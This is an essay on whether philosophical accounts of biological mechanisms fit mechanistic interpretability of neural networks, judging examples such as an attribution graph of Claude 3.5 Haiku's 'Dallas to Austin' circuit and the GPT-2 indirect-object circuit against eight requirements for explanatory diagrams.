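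A mechanist could reply that this explains a feature of the graph, and that we still need the parts to explain why light resets the clock that way. The reply works less well against Ross. A diagram of one neuron's channels doesn't explain why many different neurons behave alike, and a hundred such diagrams wouldn't either, unless someone identified what they had in common and showed that the differences didn't matter.

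### Choosing causes, parts and levels

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) makes the broader complaint that philosophers of mechanism can't distinguish good models of mechanisms from obviously bad ones. For that reason, she thinks they have barely moved beyond the slogan that some explanations show how things work.

She considers a nerve cell that releases signalling chemicals at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, the incoming chemicals open channels, sodium enters, and a wave of channel openings travels along the cell. Calcium then enters at the far end, and small packets of the chemicals fuse with the membrane and empty outside. Franklin-Hall constructs three other models of the same cell. Each is accurate, has organised parts and leads from the right input to the right output:

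| What the model describes | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- |
| The incoming chemicals make the membrane vibrate, and calcium entry follows the vibration | The vibration is a side effect and causes nothing later in the process |
| The cell consists of four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next | The chunks are arbitrary |
| Every atom in the cell moves according to physical laws | The description is far too fine |

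Mechanists say that a model should cite causes, divide the system into its natural parts and describe it at the right level. Franklin-Hall calls these standards promissory notes, meaning that mechanists have yet to spell them out.

Franklin-Hall's charge is weakest for causes. If an experimenter could stop the vibration without disturbing anything else, the cell would still release its chemicals, so the vibration would fail Craver's test. Franklin-Hall points out that Craver borrowed his account of causation from Woodward, but the test can still rule out the bad model.

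The arbitrary chunks are harder to exclude. An experimenter could silence the second quarter of the cell and prevent the release, stimulate it and produce the release, or record from it while the whole cell works. With suitable matching, the chunk would pass all three of the 2021 experiments. Craver's signs of a real part count somewhat against it, because independent methods detect channels but would not pick out that quarter. A better reason to prefer channels is that a reader can predict more with them, such as what a poison that blocks sodium channels will do.

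By that standard, however, the atomic model should be the best. Craver's point about human memory explains why nobody would want to use it, but that is a fact about readers, not the cell. Starting from a contrast helps somewhat, because it excludes the many movements of atoms that make no difference to whether the cell releases its chemicals. But it doesn't settle whether the diagram should have an arrow for sodium entering or for the resulting change in voltage, when both are real and relevant. Siegel and Craver themselves list explanatory relevance and the appropriate level among the unresolved questions. Franklin-Hall therefore seems right about levels and partly right about parts.

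### Requirements for an explanatory diagram

Taken together, this work suggests eight requirements, though no single philosopher proposes all of them. The most disputed are those on real parts, omissions and the reader.

1. The diagram or its caption states the phenomenon. Craver says that a mechanistic explanation must begin with an accurate and complete account of what it explains.
2. Each kind of mark has a definite meaning. This comes from Perini, who was explaining how diagrams carry meaning. It is an inference from her work that a diagram can't explain anything to readers who have to guess what its arrows mean.
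3. The marks correspond to real parts, activities or features of organisation. This is Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement. Ross and Weiskopf deny that every explanatory model has to meet it.
4. Interventions support the arrows. Craver, following Woodward, says that if one thing acts on another, it should be possible to change the second by changing the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Machamer and others prefer to understand causes as specific activities, such as pulling or firing.
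5. Gaps are visible. This draws on Machamer and colleagues' distinction between sketches and schemas, and on Craver's warning about filler terms.
6. The behaviour follows from the parts and operations in the diagram. Machamer and colleagues require each stage to produce the next without a gap. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that for a feedback loop, researchers usually need a computational model to check this.
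7. The omissions make no difference to the phenomenon. This follows from Craver and Kaplan's account of relevance, and Levy and Bechtel also defend leaving such details out. They disagree about whether simplicity itself makes an explanation better, and Franklin-Hall's question about the right level remains open.
8. A reader can use the diagram to predict what would happen if a part changed. Woodward requires a model of a mechanism to let people see how the output would vary with such changes, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat explaining as something people do with representations. On Craver's view, the mechanism explains the phenomenon even if nobody can read the diagram.

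## Whether trained neural networks have mechanisms in this sense

Engineers choose how many layers a neural network has and how the layers connect. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit (or "neuron") affects another. Nobody plans what each part of the network will do, so an engineer can have a complete specification of a network without knowing how it recognises a curve or finishes a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the network's internals. They can draw a mechanism diagram only if the network has parts that do identifiable things.

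Four recent works apply the philosophy of biological mechanisms to this research. None of them is about diagrams, though two touch on them.

### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, start from the premise that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as biologists study an organism, and not just as a technical artefact. They add that the organisation that matters arises during training, that tools that explain single outputs don't reveal it, and that people need to know it to predict how a system will handle unfamiliar inputs. For example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this error, but it made sense once researchers found neurons in the network that respond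 to both images and text.

The strategies they recommend are familiar from Bechtel and his co-authors: decomposition (breaking a behaviour into simpler functions), localisation (assigning each function to a part) and recomposition (building the system back up). Their main case is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons that detect curves. The work had four steps:

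1. For each neuron in the first five layers, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They then sorted the neurons into families, such as detectors of lines, curves and colour contrasts.
2. They followed the weights back from the curve detectors to the input, to see which earlier neurons contributed.
3. They tested the curve detectors on natural images and on artificial curves with different colours and fills. This ruled out the possibility that the neurons responded only to certain curved objects.
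4. One of them set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the same design, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook regard the last step as a severe test, one that a wrong hypothesis would probably have failed. Stricker and colleagues' feedback loop in bacteria was a similar test, but Olah's group had better evidence about the original network because they could read its weights.

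The argument also requires that networks can be divided into components with different functions. Kästner and Crook say that this is a matter of degree and that only research can settle it. They mention diagrams twice, saying that explanations of whole systems "typically involve diagrams and accompanying text" and that putting the generated images into diagrams of the network made it easier to reason about how the neurons were related.

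### Whether software can have a mechanism

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2024) recommends the same three strategies but also asks whether a network counts as a mechanism. A strict mechanist wants an explanation to specify every relevant part and operation, but a network is a mathematical description. On an ordinary computer, no physical part corresponds to a neuron, and the chip multiplies large tables of numbers.

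Rabiza has two replies. The first is that a description of what a network computes restricts what hardware could run it. The description therefore counts as a "mechanism sketch", a term Rabiza takes from Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver and applies to descriptions that omit physical details on purpose. On Machamer and colleagues' definitions, it is closer to a schema, since engineers could fill in the hardware details. The second is that something defined purely mathematically can still have parts with functions. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. What the tape and the device do explains the computation, even if nobody builds the machine.

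The reply about hardware is probably enough for someone drawing a diagram. The chip seldom makes a difference to the network's answer, so on Craver and Kaplan's account of relevance, the diagram can leave it out.

Scale is a more serious problem. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that mapping a program's components would not be enough when those components are as small, simple and numerous as the neurons in a deep network. Rabiza answers that researchers can map larger units, such as the curve circuit, but accepts that this may work only for small subsystems. The curve study explained a family of ten neurons in a network with 22 layers and more than five million parameters.

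### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a network:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself and not a larger product built around it, such as a chatbot that can use other software.
- It is ontic, meaning that the parts it describes are real.
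- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes from cause to effect step by step without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

The demand for real parts is similar to Craver's, and the demand for no gaps is similar to that of Machamer and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main premise is that a network can handle new inputs only because it has learned regularities in its training data, so it must contain some structure that explains its behaviour. They infer that an explanation can match this structure well or badly. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its values for each layer are close to the network's real activations. Two explanations may therefore predict every output equally well but differ in faithfulness.

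They also say that the project depends on people being able to understand most of what matters in a network, which they conjecture without argument. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented concepts for unfamiliar things. The curve detectors can't settle this, since people already had the concept of a curve.

### Features as parts

The obvious parts to draw in a diagram of a neural network often don't match single functions, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. These parts are the neurons and, in language models, the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Many researchers now think that a network spreads each feature over many neurons and that the patterns for different features overlap.

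One way to separate them is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Rabiza describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used one to decompose the activations of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind test, a human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Activating particular features also changed the model's output in predictable ways.

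However, researchers choose how long the list of features is. In a longer list, one feature may split into several finer ones, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between the resulting lists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method assumes that few features are active at once and that they combine by simple addition. So some features may be partly products of the method.

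Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could discover them. Ion channels were also hypothetical until researchers detected them by independent methods. The curve detectors come fairly close to meeting that standard, but a feature that disappears when someone changes the length of the list does not. Features that keep turning up would have a better claim, and Rabiza reports that learned features do generalise across a range of models.

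Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network. They argue that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, that no level is the only mechanistic one, and that the most useful level depends on researchers' goals. They conclude that people should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This partly answers Franklin-Hall's objection about levels, but only once researchers have stated their goals.

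They also warn that "feature" can mean either a pattern inside the network or the thing the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They don't discuss drawings, but it follows that drawing a box labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" involves two claims, one about what the pattern does, shown by the arrows, and one about what it represents, given by the label. The label could be wrong even if every arrow is right.

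Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for such a label from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern has to carry information about the thing, the network has to use that information, and inserting the pattern when the thing is absent should make the network more likely to treat the thing as present. These tests closely resemble Craver and colleagues' three experiments on the worm's touch neuron.

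### What complete access changes

Kästner and Crook think researchers have a better chance of understanding networks than brains. Researchers know every weight, can carry out any intervention precisely and see all its effects inside the network, and can build networks that are easier to study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body. Going through the problems that biologists had with the circadian clock suggests that this removes some of them and leaves others:

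| Problem in biology | In a trained network |
| --- | --- |
| An undiscovered molecule may be involved | Gone. Researchers have the full list of units and weights |
| Rates are hard to measure | Gone. Researchers can read every number |
| An intervention may disturb other things | Partly gone. Researchers can change one number alone, but this may put the network into a state it never normally reaches |
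| One part may back up another | Remains |
| Someone has to choose the phenomenon | Remains. Researchers can try any input, but not every input |
| Someone has to choose the parts | Remains, and may be harder |

Researchers already have a network's numbers but lack a description of what some of them do together. A question mark in a network diagram would therefore stand for a missing description, not for an undiscovered part as in Dunlap's diagram of the mammalian clock.

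Interventions can mislead researchers about neural networks, as they can in biology. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues have argued that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, which gives a misleading picture of how the network works. A biologist would make a similar mistake by stimulating a worm's neuron in a way that no touch ever would.

Researchers still have to study a model's behaviour from outside to choose which phenomenon to explain. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at unusual cases and at where a model's performance breaks down, as well as at how often it succeeds.

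### Many explanations of one small network

Complete access allows a test that nobody could carry out on a cell, which is to list the possible explanations and count how many pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with networks small enough for the purpose. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including these:

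```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways for explanations of a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Two explanations can give the same answer for every input, even though their diagrams would have different parts.

They began one search by listing every possible circuit and running each with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit on average.

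They began the other search with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each group with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one input but replacing the group's activations with those from another input. If the group matches a step, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. In total, 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

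Two interpretations of what a neuron computes can both fit its behavior. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes "or" if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but "and" if only an activation above 1.5 counts.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the search that began with circuits. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

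These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Showing that a circuit works with everything else removed doesn't show that the intact network uses it. Also, both readings of the made-up neuron are rough descriptions of a neuron that adds its inputs. A diagram with the neuron labeled "adds" would cover both and be more faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because it would give the actual activations. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, since they passed interventions on the whole network.

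### Mappings that can fit anything

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Researchers often let a step correspond to a pattern across a whole layer instead. They transform the layer's activations into new variables, swap the values of one or more of them, and transform the result back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it is reversible.

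They proved that any algorithm for a task will then fit any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each output. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

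Roughly, this works because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough transformation can therefore contain the algorithm's answer for every input, along with activations that make the network produce that answer, in which case the algorithm is in the transformation rather than the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a flexible transformation, the algorithm matched untrained models with random weights in 100% of interchange interventions, even though these models could not do the task.

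With linear transformations, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the match improved roughly as the largest model learned the task. This suggests that the linear match reflected something in the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that conclusion formally. They also cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear method could miss it.

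The choice of transformation can also change where a part seems to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the comparison results could be found easily with linear transformations in the early layers, but much less well in the third. With flexible transformations, the results seemed almost equally available in every layer. A researcher using only the linear results would draw the comparisons in the early layers, but the flexible results give no reason to favor those layers.

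Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement sets no limit on how complicated the correspondence between a model and a mechanism may be. This rarely matters for the circadian clock, because PER is a molecule that biologists can purify. But without such a limit, almost any model of a neural network would meet the requirement.

One possible limit is to require that a match work for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible transformation on names absent from its own training data, it mostly failed. This is good evidence against the match, because a mechanism for choosing the right person should not depend on a particular list of names. But the flexible transformations did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new cases are.

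### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. Williams and colleagues' pluralism seems to support this reply, but it mainly concerns explanations at different levels or for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the kind of description the same. "This neuron computes 'or'" and "this group of neurons recognises curves" can both be true of one network, but two rival accounts of the same steps at the same level may not both be true.

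Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is one ideal explanation of a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs. They argue that the parts of this explanation are real, using a version of the "no miracles" argument that a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not roughly true. The XOR results weaken this argument because many incompatible explanations succeeded on the same test.

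Another reply is to make the test stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to show that whatever their explanation leaves out makes no difference. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

Researchers can also look for an intervention for which rival diagrams predict different results. If two circuits use different neurons, researchers can silence each one alone and then both together. If the network fails only when both are silent, each circuit backs up the other, like the two *Cry* genes in mice, and the diagram should include both. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, the choice between them may affect only how easily people can use them.

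Small networks trained on logic gates are very different from language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why. Their own results are mixed. Wider networks had more explanations, but networks that had to compute up to four gates at once had fewer.

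## Judging a circuit diagram of a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both the two steps and a shortcut. A simplified version of their diagram looks like this:

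```
Dallas ----> Texas ----------+
   |                         |
   |                         v
   +------ shortcut ---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
                             ^
                             |
capital ---> say a capital --+
```

Each name stands for a group of features, and each arrow means that one group makes another more active. The "say Austin" features make the model more likely to produce the word "Austin". Philosophers' work on biology suggests eight requirements for an explanatory diagram. Lindsey and colleagues were not trying to meet them, so the verdicts below are inferences.

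### How researchers draw it

A language model of this kind alternates two sorts of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, which are words or parts of words. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token, using neurons that often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to produce an attribution graph, which shows what influenced what on one prompt:

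1. Researchers train a substitute for the MLP layers. This second network, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the layers' outputs from features instead of neurons. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. They correct the substitute for one prompt. Its outputs differ from the original's, so they add the difference back as "error nodes". They also hold the attention pattern (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) at the original model's values, along with some scaling factors. The corrected version matches the original exactly, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, only on that prompt.
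3. They calculate the edges, which are the influences of active features on one another and on the answer.
4. They prune the graph, removing the features and edges that matter least to the answer.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Because so much is fixed, the edges are simple to calculate:

```
edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t
```

The weight covers every route from s to t that passes through no other feature. The input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other edges into the "Texas" feature add up to 1, the "Dallas" feature supplies two-thirds of its input.

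To prune the graph, researchers ignore the signs of the edges, scale the edges entering each node to shares that add up to 1, and multiply the shares along each path. If "Dallas" supplies two-thirds of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 30% of the input to the answer, the path through "Texas" gives "Dallas" an influence of 20%. By default, researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence. This removes roughly 90% of the nodes but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

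Researchers label a feature by reading samples of text that activate it. How they group features depends on the prompt. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection with Texas matters for this prompt.

### Testing it on the original model

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing groups of features in Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with words that were not capitals.

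They also made a graph for the same sentence with Dallas changed to Oakland, and found a group of "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

These are good results, but the example is not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

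The diagram meets two of the eight requirements, partly meets five and fails one:

| Requirement | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It states the phenomenon | Partly | The prompt and answer are exact, but one answer is not a pattern |
| Its marks have definite meanings | Partly | Each edge is a number, but people choose the boxes and labels |
| Its marks correspond to real parts | Partly | The features belong to the substitute |
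| Interventions support its arrows | Meets | Changing the main groups had the expected effects |
| Its gaps are visible | Fails | Nothing in the drawing marks what the method leaves out |
| The behaviour follows from its parts | Partly | The steps lead to "Austin", but nobody tested whether they are enough |
| Its omissions make no difference | Partly | Many omitted features are irrelevant, but probably not all |
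| A reader can predict the effect of a change | Meets | A reader could have predicted "Sacramento" |

### What an arrow means

An edge in the full graph is more definite than most arrows in biology. It stands for a number that anyone with the model and its substitute can recalculate. It shows causation rather than conversion, since "Dallas" stays active after activating "Texas". Researchers can replace the word "promotes" with a multiplication here, whereas it would be one of Craver's filler terms if nobody could say what it involved.

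A missing arrow is harder to interpret than one that is present. Ameisen and colleagues gave a research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their graph of this completion, the word "National" had hardly any influence on the answer. They suspect that it mainly affected where the model's attention went, which the graph's arrows cannot show.

The boxes are less definite than the arrows, because people choose the groups and labels. Ameisen and colleagues found how easily a label can be wrong when they studied sums such as 36 + 59. From samples of text, they thought that one feature stood for sums ending in 5. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could check this because they had run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A label such as "Texas" can't be checked as completely, because nobody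 can list every sentence about Texas.

Researchers have since automated the grouping. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that clusters neurons and writes a description of each cluster. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group features based on short descriptions. They compared its groups with human ones from 15 annotated graphs by testing whether a language model could pick out a group's members from the group's description. The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones or better. Grouping a heavily pruned graph automatically cost about five cents, whereas annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours. The automatic groups also depend less on one person's judgement, but their labels can still be wrong.

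### Whether the parts belong to the model

The 30 million features are parts of the transcoder, not of Haiku, and the transcoder could reproduce Haiku's activity by different means. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their research model, which had to name the country that is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. They compared two substitutes for the model. In the first, each feature writes to a single layer, and the graph shows a long chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce one another. The second, the cross-layer transcoder, collapses the repeated "Copenhagen" features into the first layer. This makes its graph much easier to read, but if the original model has the long chain, the graph is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark".

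The researchers also measured how well the graphs predict what happens in the original research model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. In another test, they disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but they became less similar in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains of steps.

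The experiments on Haiku are also slightly weaker evidence than they seem. Where an arrow leads directly from "Dallas" to "Texas", inhibiting "Dallas" is almost certain to weaken "Texas", because the experiment relies on the same weights that the researchers used to calculate the arrow's strength. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are a stronger test. The researchers also set features to negative multiples of their normal values, although a feature's activation is never negative when the transcoder runs normally. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

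The best evidence that the groups are real comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who used no substitute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced the Dallas question through the MLP neurons of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

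Arora and colleagues knew which groups they hoped to find, so it is not surprising that 23 of the 257 neurons fitted them. But the labels can't explain why the model's answers changed. In a set of 50 similar questions, the researchers could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron.

This approach comes closer to meeting the requirement for real parts, and it needs no error nodes for a transcoder's mistakes. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's performance, which counts against the assumption that researchers need a transcoder because neurons are too hard to interpret.

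### Error nodes and fixed attention

An error node, like a question mark in a biologist's diagram, shows that something is missing. But biologists could work out from Dunlap's diagram of the mammalian clock what the missing protein had to do. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it. It shows how large the gap is, which a question mark doesn't, but gives no clue about what would fill it.

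In some graphs, error nodes hide almost everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for password-searching malware, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. In the Dallas case, they could identify the main steps despite the errors. But simplified drawings usually leave out the error nodes, so a reader can't tell how much is missing.

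Fixed attention causes a gap that even the full graph does not mark. Ameisen and colleagues give this example of text for a model to continue:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

When "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", the model predicts "Sally". It attends to the earlier "Sally" because that word followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, not why the model attended to it. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it identified the right one.

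Ameisen and colleagues admit that this problem makes some of their graphs "essentially useless". They say they concentrated on cases where attention is not the interesting part, and the Dallas question is probably one of them. But readers can't tell this from the diagram. A simple improvement would be to use a different line, perhaps a dashed one, wherever information moves between tokens.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. A graph of a correct answer about a famous person would not show this suppression unless the researchers had known to add the inactive features.

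Filling in the attention part of these diagrams has proved difficult. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, report that Kamath and colleagues made progress by tracing which pairs of features attract attention, but usually did not get simple circuits because the computation was spread over many attention heads. Arora and colleagues also hold attention fixed, as does *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (August 2026).

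### Whether the drawn parts are enough

The corrected substitute is certain to produce "Austin", because researchers have added back everything it got wrong. This is therefore no evidence for the diagram. Without corrections, the largest substitute for Ameisen and colleagues' research model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. (They left out prompts that were very easy for the original.)

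Nobody has tested whether the few boxes in the simplified drawing could produce the answer alone. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure this for their simplified drawings, because the drawings omit features that are necessary but dull. In a graph about addition, for example, many features indicate only that the prompt contains numbers. Omitting such features may be acceptable on Craver and Kaplan's account of relevance. A feature that responds to any question about capitals helps produce "Austin", but it doesn't explain why the model outputs "Austin" instead of "Sacramento".

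Other features are harder to dismiss. Lindsey and colleagues noticed one in a late layer that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to say it. They suspect that such features regulate confidence, but are unsure of their exact role. The two-step account omits this feature, which might matter to someone who wants to know how strongly the model favours "Austin".

Because there is a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", the step through Texas might not be needed. When researchers replaced Texas with California in that step, the model answered "Sacramento", even though "Dallas" was still in the prompt and the shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin". The longer route, at least when researchers strengthen it, can therefore outweigh the shortcut. It is less clear how much each route contributes in normal use.

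### From one prompt to many

In Bogen and Woodward's terms, a single completion is closer to data than to a phenomenon. The edges, attention pattern and errors in the Dallas graph all come from one prompt. Researchers need evidence from other prompts to support a general schema such as city → state → capital. The California swap provides some, because it shows that another state can fill the middle place in the schema.

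Patel and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They wrote 100 questions, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Their software found a group of features for the right state or country in 97 cases. It missed features that were present in two of the others, and the pruned graph for the third had none. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

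The language model that formed the groups was given the prompt, so the question about Dallas may have biased it toward finding a "Texas" group. That bias can't explain the experiment's effect on the answers. But the experiment did not test what activates "Texas", so it supports the middle box better than the arrow leading to it. The same software also did badly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

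The schema now has support from models made by Anthropic, Google and Meta, with different methods used to divide up each model, which is much better evidence than the original diagram could give. Other attribution graphs may not generalise as well, because this sentence pattern is unusually regular and the people who wrote the questions knew what the middle step should be. Newer versions of the method may also cover less. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to models that generate images, but each graph explains only one feature's activity at one position and one step of the generation process.

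### An older circuit and its negative heads

Researchers have had longer to revise the diagram in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which shows how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defined the phenomenon over many such sentences, which they generated by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

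Their parts were attention heads, which are the units that make up an attention layer. GPT-2 small has 144, and the circuit contains 26. They worked backwards from the answer, as in Darden's backward chaining, and found three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice and signal where the first "John" was.
2. Other heads pass this signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John".
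3. The "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

This diagram shows why attention goes to one name and not the other, which is much of what an attribution graph leaves out. But unlike an attribution graph, it does not explain the MLP layers, even though the model failed at the task when Wang and colleagues removed all of those layers except the first.

The diagram also includes two "negative name mover" heads, which attend to names and make them less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. In 2023 Callum McDougall and colleagues studied one of them on ordinary text and reinterpreted its function as copy suppression. If earlier layers already favour a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely to be repeated. This description of the same head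 is more general and more definite, and it doesn't depend on the original task.

Similar heads can do different jobs in different models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in the larger GPT-2 medium that seems to suppress the wrong name directly, which helps the model answer correctly. A reader who took the 2022 diagram as a schema for both models would have been wrong about this head.

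Since then, researchers have largely turned from whole heads to smaller parts, because one head can do many unrelated jobs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) redraws the circuit using features instead of heads, and also traces which features attract attention. Its groups of features closely match the original groups of heads, so a different method supports this part of the diagram. The 2022 diagram is now mainly of historical interest, but the task is still useful for testing new methods, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

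### What a faithfulness score measures

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues "knocked out" every head outside it by replacing the head's output with an average. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They called this a test of faithfulness.

They also realised that the faithfulness test was not enough. If a model contains two identical circuits and either one can do the job, a diagram of just one would pass. So they added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked that both still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they chose heads at random or removed one class at a time, but failed when they searched for the most damaging combination. The gap between circuit and model then reached 87% of the model's original preference, coincidentally the same figure as the faithfulness score.

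Backup heads were one concern in judging the circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5% because other heads took over, much as one *Cry* gene can compensate for the loss of the other in mice.

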